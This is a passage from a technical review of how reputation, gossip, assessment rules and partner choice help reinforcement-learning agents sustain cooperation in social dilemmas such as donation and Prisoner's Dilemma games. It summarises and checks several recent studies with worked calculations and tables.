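A small calculation shows how much damage this does. Let g be the share of partners that help only the good, and m the share that help only the bad. A good name gains an agent the help of the first group and loses it the help of the second, so helping a good partner pays only if

γ(g − m) > c/b.

Suppose 40% of partners help only the good and 30% help only the bad. Although 70% will cooperate with somebody, g − m is only 0.1, so at b/c = 5 the learner does better to defect. At that ratio, one reading of the labels must lead the other by about 20 percentage points before it is worth following. At b/c = 10, a lead of about 10 points is enough, and chance produces that more often, which fits the partial success at that ratio.

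### Seeded agents and a reward for self-play

If learners can't agree on what the labels mean, a designer can set the meaning for them. Anastassacos and colleagues seeded the population with agents that never learn and always help partners labelled good, and only those partners. At b/c = 5, the seeded agents had little effect until they made up 20% of the population, when cooperation suddenly became reliable. The same share was enough in populations of other sizes.

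The calculation above gives almost exactly this figure. With m = 0 and γ = 0.99, g must be above 0.202. Two seeded agents out of ten are two of a learner's nine possible partners, or 22%, while one would be only 11%.

The learners adopted the seeded agents' policy of helping good partners and refusing bad ones, rather than simply becoming more generous, and the opposite reading of the labels disappeared. Helping everyone doesn't last under stern judging because an agent that does so loses its good reputation whenever it meets a bad partner. Seeding had much less effect under the rule that gave everyone a bad reputation.

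The other remedy changes what the agents want. After each encounter, an agent also imagines playing against a copy of itself with the same reputation, and the result counts towards its reward. If U is the real payoff, S the payoff against the copy, and k the weight on self-play, the reward is

R = (1 − k)U + kS.

(The paper calls its weight α, and its printed formula attaches α to the real payoff. Its results can't be read that way. They describe α = 1 as self-play drowning out the environment, with cooperation near 50%, whereas α = 1 in the printed formula would be ordinary Q-learning, which hardly cooperated at all. The α in the results is therefore k. The printed version lives on in later work, including Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, whose weight β applies to the real payoff.)

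Suppose an agent meets a partner with the same reputation as its own. Helping lowers its payoff by c in the real encounter, but a policy of helping also earns it b − c against its copy. Helping raises its overall payoff if k is above c/b, which is 0.2 in the example. This incentive doesn't depend on how other agents behave, so it can start cooperation among defectors.

Self-play alone raised cooperation to at most 75%. The paper gives the best weight, k, as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another. With k = 0.6, agents used reputation-dependent policies almost 90% of the time, but some helped only those with good reputations and others only those with bad ones. Seeded agents solve this problem, and far fewer are needed once self-play has made the learners willing to cooperate. With k = 0.6 and only 5% seeded agents, cooperation reached at least 90%.

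Both remedies require a good deal of control. Someone has to supply the seeded agents and accept whatever they lose while others are still learning. Only whoever sets the agents' rewards can use self-play, and an agent trained this way is no longer purely self-interested. In an open market, a company would have little reason to give its trading agent a reward that discounts the money it makes.

### Later experiments with learners

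Learners have done better since 2021, in some cases without either remedy. Geng and colleagues proved that all eight of the leading rules can sustain cooperation among Q-learners if γ > c/b and agents nearly always know their partner's reputation. In their simulations, agents that initially always defected could learn to cooperate under each rule. They attribute this to random variation in the experiences agents learn from, which can move a population out of defection. Larger samples average out this variation, making that shift less likely.

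This result doesn't overturn the earlier one, because the two set-ups differ in several ways. In Geng and colleagues' main simulations, for example, agents start by choosing entirely at random, and the share of random choices gradually falls to 1%. Anastassacos and colleagues kept that share at 10% throughout. Nobody has yet shown which differences matter.

Orzan and colleagues tried the same ingredients on deep Q-learners, which use a neural network in place of a table of estimates. Each agent had four coins and could pay them into a common pot, which the game multiplied by a factor f and split between the two players. The agents saw only a noisy version of f. With f = 1.5 the game is a social dilemma, because both get 6 if both pay in and 4 if neither does, but an agent that pays in alone gets 3 while its partner gets 7. Paying in is always the better choice when f = 3.5 and never when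 f = 0.5.

The researchers adapted stern judging so that reputations stayed fixed whenever f was below 1, because agents should not lose a good reputation for refusing to waste coins. Uncertainty about f made agents cooperate less, even where cooperating was in their own interest. Adding either the rule or self-play alone then increased cooperation, both in the dilemma and where interests coincided. These agents did better than Q-learners did in 2021, even though the dilemma here is harder, with a b/c of only 3. One possible reason is that they also trained on games in which cooperating is always in their own interest, and carried some of that habit into the dilemma.

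Other researchers change the learning method. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2025 method called LR2, which scales an agent's rewards according to its reputation, so a good reputation is valuable from the start. The paper itself proposes that each agent build a model of how the others respond to reputations. The agent can then calculate how changing its behaviour would affect how others treat it later, instead of learning this by trial and error.

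### Rules that treat groups differently

High cooperation can still leave some agents out. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided a population into a 90% majority and a 10% minority. Agents could see which group a partner belonged to, and the assessment rule could judge encounters within a group differently from encounters between groups. For example, an agent might face stern judging when dealing with its own group and image scoring when dealing with the other. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

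They first checked all 65,536 combinations of rules and strategies for stability. If the majority always defects, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a defecting minority doesn't stop the majority from cooperating. Some biased rules supported a stable outcome in which members of the majority helped only one another and the minority always defected, but biased rules didn't always lead to unfair results. The fairest and most cooperative rules all used simple standing or stern judging for both kinds of encounter, though not necessarily the same one for each.

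Smit and Santos then tested some of these rules on 45 majority and 5 minority Q-learners, with b/c = 10. Several rules that had done well in theory produced less cooperation than predicted, less fairness, or both. Stern judging came close to the predicted levels, far above the 40% that Anastassacos and colleagues had found at the same b/c.

The difference may come from how the agents learn. When an agent in Smit and Santos's simulation receives help, it credits the benefit directly to its last action as a donor. This builds in the link between how an agent acts and how it is later treated, which the learners in the 2021 study had to discover. Even so, cooperation under stern judging became less likely at lower b/c, and it then depended heavily on how many agents were initially willing to help good partners.

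In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, a shorter companion paper, Smit and Santos (2024) applied stern judging within groups and image scoring between them. Some populations learned to cooperate fairly, but often only the majority benefited. Group size probably plays a part. A minority agent has 45 potential partners in the other group and 4 in its own, so image scoring, the weaker rule, applies to over 90% of its encounters, compared with about 10% for a majority agent. A designer could give both groups the same pair of rules and still leave the smaller one much worse off.

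### When the agents do the judging

In all these experiments the designer chose the assessment rule and made sure that everyone's reputation followed it. Anastassacos and colleagues also tried removing the imposed rule, so that agents had to learn how to judge as well as how to act. After each encounter, an agent picked at random gave each of the two players a 1 or a 0. Judging earned no direct reward, and sensible verdicts could benefit the judge only much later, if they helped to make reputations informative.

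Without help, the agents soon learned to defect all the time, and reputations never came to mean anything. When half the population were seeded agents, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%. Self-play worked better than seeding, but the agents' policies remained uncoordinated. With half the population seeded and k = 0.6, cooperation reached 80%.

These agents settled on image scoring about 75% of the time. Under this rule, an agent that refuses to help a cheat damages its own reputation. That weakness matters less when half the population consists of seeded agents, which keep refusing bad partners regardless of the effect on their own reputations.

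## Letting agents learn and share their judgements

Even when Anastassacos and colleagues let the agents do the judging, one judge's verdict set the player's reputation for everyone. Without a shared record, each agent has only its own opinions of the others. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, these opinions come to differ because agents see different encounters and sometimes misread what they see.

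### How private opinions undermine cooperation

Suppose A has seen B cheat and refuses to help it. D, who thinks B is good, sees the refusal. Under stern judging, D now considers A bad, even though A thought its refusal was justified. When D later refuses to help A, every agent that still considers A good judges D to be bad.

An agent that helps only partners it considers good gets a bad verdict whenever it and the observer disagree about the partner. If a share x of opinions are bad, and opinions are independent, the chance of a disagreement is 2x(1 − x). This becomes the new share of bad opinions, so a small share nearly doubles with each round of acting and judging. Starting from 1%, it passes 49% after eight rounds.

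Reputations are useless at 50%, because if half the observers think B is good, A pleases that half by helping B and the other half by refusing. A's reputation is the same either way, so A does better to refuse and save c. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) confirm in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* that private opinions under stern judging always lead to a population of defectors, however large b/c is and however rare errors are.

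The other textbook rules also do worse when agents misperceive each other's actions. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* that most of the leading eight stop being stable and the rest can't sustain full cooperation. Stern judging drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom. According to *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025), it splits a population into many hostile groups and produces the least cooperation of the eight.

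Gossip can repair this by bringing opinions back together. Kawakatsu and her co-authors modelled two kinds. In one, agents repeatedly pick a random peer and adopt its opinion of a third agent. In the other, each agent consults the same source with probability Q and otherwise keeps its own view. The two kinds turn out to be mathematically equivalent, and the second settles a share Q² of all disagreements. With b/c = 5 and 2% errors in both acting and judging, their equations give the following for a population that helps only partners it considers good:

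| Chance of consulting the common source | Disagreements settled | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | collapses |
| 33% | 11% | 55%, barely stable |
| 57% | 33% | 69% |
| 84% | 70% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 94% |

A little gossip is therefore enough to keep defectors out, but high cooperation takes much more gossip. The agents in this model also have an easier task than learning agents, because they are given an assessment rule and copy whichever strategy earns most. In the methods below, agents must learn how to act, how to judge, or both.

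### Putting neighbours' ratings into the reward

LR2, the method that scales an agent's rewards by its reputation, comes from Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed 400 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours and two neural networks, one for acting and one for rating. Training works like this:

1. Each agent cooperates with or defects against all its neighbours and collects a total payoff u.
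2. Each agent rates every neighbour between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the ratings it receives.
3. The acting network learns from the reward r = βu + (1 − β)Pu, where β sets how much of the payoff the agent keeps regardless of its reputation.
4. The agents play again with their updated acting networks. The rating network learns from how well each neighbour now treats the agent compared with its other neighbours, minus a penalty for disagreeing with other agents' ratings.

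(The printed formula for the comparison in step 4 adds up each neighbour's difference from the average, which always comes to zero. The software presumably handles neighbours one at a time.)

Mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 1 per neighbour, and mutual defection gives 0. A defector gets T from a cooperator, who gets a negative payoff S. With T = 1.3 and β = 0.6, a defector among cooperators whose reputation has fallen to zero has a training reward of 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 per neighbour, while a cooperator with a perfect reputation has 1, so cooperating is now the better choice. Among defectors, defecting is still better, because it brings zero while cooperating brings a loss at any reputation. This fits what happened on the grid, where cooperators dwindled at first, survived in clusters, and spread once the agents had learned to give defectors low ratings.

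With T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, LR2 reached 98% cooperation, while agents that could see reputations but whose rewards didn't depend on them reached 0%. In a milder dilemma (T = 1.1, S = −0.1), those agents reached 95%, so tying rewards to reputation matters mainly when the temptation to defect is strong.

The method is fragile, though. With S at −0.33, small increases in T were enough to destroy most of the cooperation:

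| Share of agents cooperating | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| LR2, eight neighbours instead of four | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LR2, 10% of agents ignore reputation | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Image scoring | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Simple standing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Stern judging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

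LR2 is hardly better than image scoring, and simple standing does better than LR2 in the two hardest games, so Ren and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that LR2 consistently beats the fixed rules. Lowering β to 0.5 helps far more than learning the ratings, and keeps cooperation above 90% in all four games. It also makes the agents less self-interested, since more of their reward then depends on how their neighbours judge them.

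Agents did best when the penalty for disagreeing with other raters had a weight of 0.2. In the hardest game, a weight of 1 gave the worst result.

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the reward formula itself. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets a negative payoff, and scaling it by reputation makes the loss largest for the agents with the best reputations. With β = 0.6 and S = −0.33, an exploited agent loses 0.33 if its reputation is perfect but only 0.20 if its reputation is zero. Early in training, when exploitation is common, this discourages the most highly rated agents from cooperating.

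The objection is sound, but LR2 never makes a loss larger than it really is, because the multiplier never exceeds 1. The objection may also not apply to LR2's published code. *The Reciprocity Gradient* reports that, by default, this code adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff instead of multiplying the two. Adding avoids magnifying losses, but it rewards agents directly for having a good reputation.

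### Learning to judge from game rewards alone

COOPER, the method that Song and his co-authors propose instead, leaves the reward alone. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, and nothing tells it in advance that a high score is good. All scores start at 0. At each step:

1. A gossip module combines the agent's scores with those of its neighbours in a communication network.
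2. The policy chooses an action, given the partner's score and the agent's estimate of its own reputation.
3. After the game, an interaction module adjusts the partner's score on the basis of the last two encounters between the pair.

The reward from the game is the single training signal for all three parts. During training, the policy receives the scores as they are after step 3, so the latest encounter also helps train the modules that produced those scores.

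Most of the tests used ten agents in a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, a harder ratio than in most of the experiments so far. In a network with a few well-connected hubs, cooperation reached 73%. Ordinary learners without the reputation modules ended up defecting. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers removed the gossip module. It never emerged when they removed the interaction module, which left agents sharing scores that none of them had checked against behaviour first-hand.

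COOPER also did well when it joined agents that already had a reputation system. The researchers put one COOPER agent among nine that defected unless their partner's score was above 0.5. It cooperated until they trusted it, and began to score them highly once they cooperated in return. Its gossip raised their scores with one another, and they started to cooperate among themselves too. For these tests, training also penalised the agent for straying from its neighbours' average opinion, so it did not learn from game rewards alone. In a mixed group, COOPER cooperated slightly less with partners that always cooperated, and so took some advantage of them.

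The coin game was harder. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid and earn 1 for each coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. COOPER's cooperation improved only moderately. A cooperative act here takes many moves instead of one, and Song and colleagues suggest that the agents need more history to judge it.

The rule that COOPER agents learned among themselves is very different from the leading eight. In a network where everyone talks to everyone, an agent lowers a partner's score by about 1 after helping it and raises the score by about 1 after refusing. It helps partners whose score is above −0.3 and refuses those below −0.6. Two such agents start at 0 and both help, which takes both scores to −1. They both refuse in the next interaction, which returns the scores to 0, and the cycle repeats, so they cooperate half the time.

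Song and his co-authors describe this as an equilibrium. They calculate that an agent that defects out of turn gains 0.5 and then loses 0.3 when play swaps round, leaving it with the same 0.2 it would have earned anyway. But they assume that the agent then goes back to the rule. As they describe it, the rule depends on what the scoring agent did, not on what its partner did. A partner that always defected would therefore still receive help every second time, and would collect 0.5 per cycle instead of 0.2. The learned modules may be more discriminating than this summary. If they aren't, the agents are taking turns, which is possible because the same pairs keep meeting, and a high score is weak evidence of good conduct.

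Cooperation also depended heavily on the number of agents and the starting scores. It fell from 73% with 10 agents to 40% with 30 and 34% with 60. The researchers suspect that information spreads too slowly in larger networks, where a message needs about three hops instead of one or two. However, all three populations trained for the same number of steps, so slower learning could account for part of the drop. Starting every score at 1 instead of 0 cut cooperation to 38%.

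### Calculating how a reputation pays off

COOPER and LR2 both learn by trial and error, which is slow when the reward for helping arrives through several other agents. A helps B, B rates A, and the rating later leads C to help A. By then A has had many other encounters, so it can't easily tell which of them led to C's help. *The Reciprocity Gradient* calls this the influence attribution problem.

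It proposes calculating the effect instead. Agents in this version of the donation game can give any amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient then gives the donor a rating in the same range. From its model of how each of the others gives and rates, the learner works out what a slightly larger gift would do:

change in reward = −c + b × (change in rating per unit given) × (change in reputation per unit of rating) × (change in the next partner's gift per unit of reputation)

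If b = 5, c = 1 and the three factors are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, a learner that gives one more unit loses 1 and gets back 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.8, so it should give more. The full method adds up the effects on all later partners, including effects that come through changes in other agents' reputations. It applies the same calculation to the ratings the learner gives.

In a test with one permanent defector and one agent whose generosity depended on both players' reputations, the learner earned 99% of what it would have earned under full cooperation. LR2 and the standard methods learned to give almost nothing. When each pair met only once, the learner's earnings dropped to 79%, and it rated everyone alike, though it still gave selectively.

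These results cover a narrower case than COOPER's, because only one agent learned and the others followed fixed rules that already rewarded a good reputation. An agent joining an established marketplace is in much the same position. Nobody has shown that a whole population using this method would develop a reputation system from nothing, and each agent's models of the others would be harder to keep accurate if they were all learning at once.

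### How far opinions should travel

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, fix the assessment rule and vary the reach of gossip instead. Each agent forms opinions from what it sees and then averages them with those of all agents within a certain distance. At a distance of zero it hears nobody else's opinions, and at an infinite distance it hears everyone's. The average of the whole population's opinions of an agent, smoothed over time, gives its reputation E, between −1 and 1. The agent learns from

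reward = payoff + E.

In Wu and Silva's Prisoner's Dilemma, 15 agents sat at three tables of five, reshuffled every round, and each chose one action to play against its whole table. Agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds with reputation and always defected without it. How far gossip could travel made little difference. Wu and Silva think this is because each agent watches four others every round and soon knows most of the population first-hand. They plotted no results for a gossip distance of zero in this game, so we can't tell whether gossip was needed.

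The reward for reputation may explain the 95% by itself. Defecting always gains an agent 1 point in this game, but cooperating earns a positive verdict, and defecting against a cooperator earns a negative one. Among cooperators, an agent that always cooperates therefore gets a payoff of 2 plus about 1 for reputation, or about 3 in total, while one that always defects gets 3 minus about 1, or about 2. A patient learner would do better by cooperating, even if no agent treated another differently because of its reputation. To show that the agents were withholding help from defectors, the experiment would need a version in which agents could see reputations but received no reward for their own.

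In Harvest, a more demanding test, ten agents collect apples that grow back more slowly as fewer are left nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for a while. Agents without reputation stripped the field and ended with a return of roughly 50 each, while all the groups with reputation exceeded 110.

That includes the group with no gossip, so most of the gain came from something other than gossip. A likely source is the assessment rule, which gives agents a bad mark for taking one of the last two apples in view and a good mark for leaving it. The designers therefore put conservation into the reward. The name "no gossip" is also slightly misleading. Agents in that group heard nobody's opinions, but the reputation that entered their reward was still an average over the whole population, which some central system had to compute.

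Wider gossip raised returns a little further, made the harvest last longer, and helped agents aim the beam at those with bad reputations. But returns were less equal when every agent heard all the gossip. Wu and Silva suggest this was because an agent with a bad reputation became a target wherever it went and had little chance to recover. They consider sharing opinions only with nearby agents the best compromise, because it kept most of the benefit without the added inequality.

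They kept the assessment rule and the averaging fixed to separate the effect of spreading opinions from the effect of learning to judge. They set the weight on reputation to 1 because E stays between −1 and 1. Agents receive the reputation bonus at every step, so over a Harvest episode of 1,000 steps it can add up to nearly 1,000, far more than the 110 or so that an agent earns from apples.

They also assume that agents report their opinions honestly, and list this as a limitation. It is a serious limitation for self-interested agents, which could gain by disparaging their competitors. When Song and his co-authors let COOPER agents manipulate the information they passed on, cooperation fell from 73% to 47%. Stanford (2024) reports a similar result from a gossip model by Michele Gelfand and her colleagues, in which cooperation thrived only when the gossip was accurate.

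### Choosing a method when observation is poor

Sharing opinions helps most when observation is sparse. Geng and colleagues showed that cooperation under image scoring requires γq > c/b. Suppose c/b is 0.2, γ is close to 1, and each agent has first-hand knowledge of 10% of its partners. Cooperation fails because q is 0.1. If an agent can also ask two honest others who each know a different, random 10%, q rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 0.27, and cooperation becomes worthwhile. Asking only one would raise q to 0.19, which is slightly too low.

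Sparse observation may do less damage where agents keep graded scores. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that sparse observation mainly affects how opinions converge and leaves the conditions for cooperation largely unchanged. A designer should at least let agents keep an old opinion until they have new evidence, as Wu and Silva do, so that defectors don't get the benefit of the doubt whenever their latest actions go unseen.

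If agents see only their own surroundings, sharing opinions locally is a reasonable start in a small group. In a large group, peer-to-peer sharing takes a lot of communication. In the model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, reaching the 11% in the table above takes about 12 rounds of copying in a population of 100, and about 118 in a population of 1,000. Consulting a common source a third of the time has the same effect at any population size, but whoever runs the source can bias everybody's opinions at once. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that biased gossip can help or harm cooperation, depending on the direction and strength of the bias.

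When information is noisy, agents need a different assessment rule as well as more communication. Stern judging is a poor choice unless something keeps opinions closely aligned. Scores with more than two levels are a promising alternative. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that such scores can keep cooperation stable when information is imperfect. Agents should also check whether each source's gossip matches what they later see for themselves. TRAVOS already does this, and Song and colleagues suggest adding it to COOPER.

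The choice also depends on who controls the agents. A company that trains all of them can put reputation into their rewards, as LR2 and Gossip Agents do, but cooperation will probably suffer if even a tenth of the agents ignore reputation. A marketplace open to other people's agents can't set their rewards, but it can publish a common record and apply a fixed rule such as simple standing, which performed better than LR2's learned ratings where the temptation to defect was strongest.

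## Letting agents choose their partners

In most of the experiments so far, agents were paired at random or by a fixed network. An agent that distrusted its partner could refuse to help but could not switch to another. In a market, a buyer that distrusts one seller can go to another, using a trust score or whatever it can see of sellers' past behavior to choose. When agents can choose their partners, a good record brings an agent more business as well as better treatment.

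### Choosing partners who cannot refuse

Anastassacos and colleagues let 20 Q-learners choose their partners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one agent defects, it gets 4 and its partner gets 0. In every round, each agent picks a partner, who can't refuse, and the pair plays once. The agent sees only each candidate's last action, and uses one neural network to pick and another to play. Picking earns no reward of its own, so the agent has to learn from the game's rewards which partners to choose.

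An agent that sees only its partner's last action has four ways to play: always cooperate, always defect, copy that action, or do the opposite. Anastassacos and colleagues call copying tit-for-tat, but it is strictly a form of indirect reciprocity, because the partner may have played its last action with a different agent.

| Episode | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 | They can't yet pick partners well, and nearly all learn to defect |
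| 2,500 to 5,000 | They pick agents that have just cooperated, and mostly exploit them |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | Tit-for-tat spreads, exploitation falls, and mutual cooperation overtakes it at about 10,000 |
| From about 15,000 | Most games end in mutual cooperation |

By episode 10,000, about 90% of the partners that agents picked had cooperated in their previous game. When paired at random instead, the agents quickly learned to defect and kept defecting.

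Partner choice helps start cooperation, which the leading eight assessment rules don't do. In a population of defectors, an agent that cooperates, even by accident, attracts partners in the next round. Most of them come to exploit it, but it plays more games than the others, so it has more chances to meet another cooperator. As tit-for-tat spreads, exploiters do worse, because an agent that has just cooperated may well be a tit-for-tat player that will defect against them.

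The payoffs may have helped too. Adding one point to every payoff of a donation game changes nothing when all agents play equally often. When popular agents play more, the extra point rewards them for it, since even mutual defection earns each player 1. The extra point isn't essential, though. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) used payoffs under which each agent loses 0.2 from mutual defection. With partner selection, mutual cooperation still exceeded 50% in some versions of the experiment.

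Most of the agents in the original experiment ended up playing tit-for-tat, but those that always cooperated earned the most. A tit-for-tat agent that defects against a defector has a defection as its last action, so fewer agents pick it in the next round. Image scoring has the same flaw. Agents that always cooperate avoid this problem and benefit from the tit-for-tat agents, which make exploitation unprofitable. If too many agents always cooperated, too few would punish defectors and exploitation would become profitable again.

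Cooperation depends on a moderate rate of exploration. The agents chose a random action 5% of the time when playing, so a committed cooperator defected by accident in one game out of 40. With 20 games a round and two agents in each, there was about one accidental defection per round once everyone cooperated. At higher rates, the population went through the phases faster but ended up cooperating less. At lower rates, it didn't reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. Random choices produce the few early cooperative acts that picky partners can respond to, but later they make reliable agents look unreliable.

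### Leaving instead of choosing

Free choice assumes that agents can see everyone's last action and can pair with anyone they like, even without the other's consent. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) asked whether a much weaker power, the ability to leave a partner, would be enough. The first pairs are random, and before each later round either agent can end the pairing, which sends both into a pool for random rematching. An agent sees only its current partner's last action, even if the partner is new and took that action against someone else. Exploiting a cooperator earns 5 instead of 4, so the temptation to defect is greater.

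Earlier researchers had imposed a rule called Out-for-Tat, under which an agent stays with a partner that cooperated and leaves one that defected. Leung and Turrini let 20 Q-learners find their own rules over episodes of 20 rounds. The agents first learned to defect and switched partners constantly. They learned to cooperate only after Out-for-Tat and a rule of always staying had spread, and they did so through a mixture of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. Nearly 80% were cooperating by episode 100,000, and the rate later settled at around 85%. Imposing Out-for-Tat from the start also raised cooperation above 80%, and defection fell sooner.

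Out-for-Tat is easier to learn than tit-for-tat. An agent benefits from keeping a cooperative partner whether it means to cooperate with that partner or exploit it, and it loses nothing by leaving a defector. By the end of the run that Leung and Turrini examined closely, the cooperators had found one another and stayed together, and most decisions to leave came from agents that always defected.

Leaving deters defection only if good partners are hard to replace. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, proved this for agents that learn by gradually shifting the probability of each action towards whatever brings more reward. Each agent cooperates with some probability whatever its partner does, so the loss of a partner is the only sanction. With a benefit b and a cost c, and episodes of two rounds, learning under Out-for-Tat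 pushes agents towards cooperation if

b × V > 2c,

where V is the variance of the cooperation probabilities across the population. An agent pays c for cooperating in each round. In return, cooperating in the first round lets it keep a partner that also cooperated, and this partner is probably better than a random replacement. How much better depends on V. If every agent cooperates half the time, V is zero and any replacement is just as good. V is largest, at 0.25, when half the agents always cooperate and half never do, and b then has to be above 8c. (The paper says 4c, but its own formula gives 8c.) The condition becomes easier to meet in longer episodes.

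Defection took over when agents always stayed with their partners or always switched. The reverse of Out-for-Tat keeps a pair together only if both defected. Over two rounds it does as well as Out-for-Tat, because a defector then risks being stuck with another defector. In simulations with 1,000 agents, both rules produced one cluster of cooperators and another of defectors, so the defectors never disappeared. Faster learning could start cooperation even among identical agents, because chance then made their behaviour diverge, creating the variance that the condition requires.

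The speed at which agents can change partners also matters in networks. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini simulated 1,000 agents with an average of 30 neighbours each. The agents learned when to cut a tie, but decided whether to cooperate by copying successful neighbours. Out-for-Tat became the dominant rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and full cooperation emerged if agents could change ties fast enough relative to copying. At intermediate speeds, some agents kept every tie they had, including those to defectors, and this loyalty limited cooperation. In the hardest game, each tie between a cooperator and a defector gave the cooperator a payoff of -1 and the defector a payoff of 2.

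### Why agents defect on new partners

If agents can't see a new partner's past, a defector can leave before anyone retaliates. When strangers cooperate at once and a new partner is always available, the same payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 give 4 a round to an agent that defects and leaves every time, and 3 a round to one that stays and cooperates.

Now suppose that every new pair starts with one round of mutual defection and then cooperates for as long as both keep it up. Let δ be the chance that an agent gets to play another round, whether with its old partner or a new one. An agent in a cooperative pair earns 3 now and expects 3δ from the next round if it stays. If it defects and leaves, it earns 4 now but only 1 in the opening round with its next partner, which is worth δ. After that, both choices lead to 3 a round. Staying is at least as good when

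3 + 3δ ≥ 4 + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

Each opening round of defection costs an agent 2 compared with cooperation. With k opening rounds and a payoff of T for exploiting a cooperator, the condition is

2(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ T − 3.

This gives the lowest δ at which staying pays:

| Opening rounds of defection | T = 4 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 1 | 0.50 | never, if δ is below 1 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
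| 3 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Agents must accept lower payoffs in the opening rounds of each new partnership, even when both partners are honest. The same logic helps explain why communities whose members can change their names treat newcomers poorly.

In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) repeated the experiment in which agents could leave their partners, but hid each new partner's past behaviour. An agent could learn one policy for its first round with a partner and another for later rounds. Most agents learned to defect in the first round and then cooperate if the pairing lasted. Cooperation reached about 75% after 5 million episodes. Some agents also learned to leave any partner that cooperated in the first round, which let them exploit it without facing retaliation.

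Two agents that strictly copied each other would repeat the opening defection forever, so at least one has to forgive it. The populations ended up as a mix of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, and a pair with one of each can start cooperating.

The 75% is higher than expected from the table, because exploiting a cooperator earned 5 in this experiment, and one opening round of defection shouldn't be enough to deter that. Over 20 rounds, an agent that defects once, then cooperates and stays with its partner earns 58. One that always defects and changes partners every two rounds earns 60, if every new partner follows the usual opening. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that no cooperative equilibrium exists when a deviation merely restarts a two-step sequence. They point out that leaving has worse consequences in their populations, because the agents looking for partners are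 likely to include many defectors. An agent that leaves can therefore expect more than one bad round before it finds another cooperator.

When the researchers also gave agents a separate policy for the second round, most learned to defect in the first two rounds and cooperate from the third. The table gives two opening rounds as the minimum at T = 5, but mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. Russell and colleagues think the extra options made it harder for agents to tell which strategies would bring higher rewards in the long run. Two opening rounds also take up a tenth of a 20-round episode, even if the pair never separates.

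### Visibility, refusal and the cost of leaving

A designer has to decide how much of an agent's history to show, who may refuse a partner, and whether leaving should cost anything.

Agents need to see some behaviour outside their own games. A defector in a large group can cheat many partners before its behaviour becomes widely known. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues again let agents choose their partners freely, but each agent remembered only the last action it had seen from each of the others. When agents had only their own experience to go on, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The figure rose above 40% when both partners, not just the one that chose, learned from a meeting whom to choose in future.

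Adding one random observer to each game raised mutual cooperation above 90% in a population of 30, as each agent saw about four other agents a round instead of two. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, and a second observer brought it back above 90%. Leung and colleagues confirmed that exploration has to be moderate. An exploration rate of 5% kept mutual cooperation below 80%, apparently because more agents became unconditional cooperators and the population resisted defectors less well.

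Information about candidates can also help exploiters. When agents see only a candidate's last action, a defector can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat player that has just cooperated. When Son and colleagues also showed agents each candidate's identity, mutual cooperation fell below 30% because defectors learned which agents always cooperate and which retaliate. Showing the last 5 or 10 actions along with identities brought mutual cooperation back above 50%, no longer significantly different from the versions without identities. A marketplace that gives agents lasting identifiers should therefore publish more than the latest action.

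Letting agents refuse to play protects cooperators from exploiters that seek them out. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) placed 900 agents on a grid where two neighbours play only if both agree. Early in training, neighbouring cooperators agreed to play 77% of the time and neighbouring defectors 45%. Memory also helped sustain cooperation. When exploiting a cooperator earned a reward of 1.22 and mutual cooperation earned 1, agents that remembered four rounds still mostly cooperated, but only 19% of agents that used the current round alone did.

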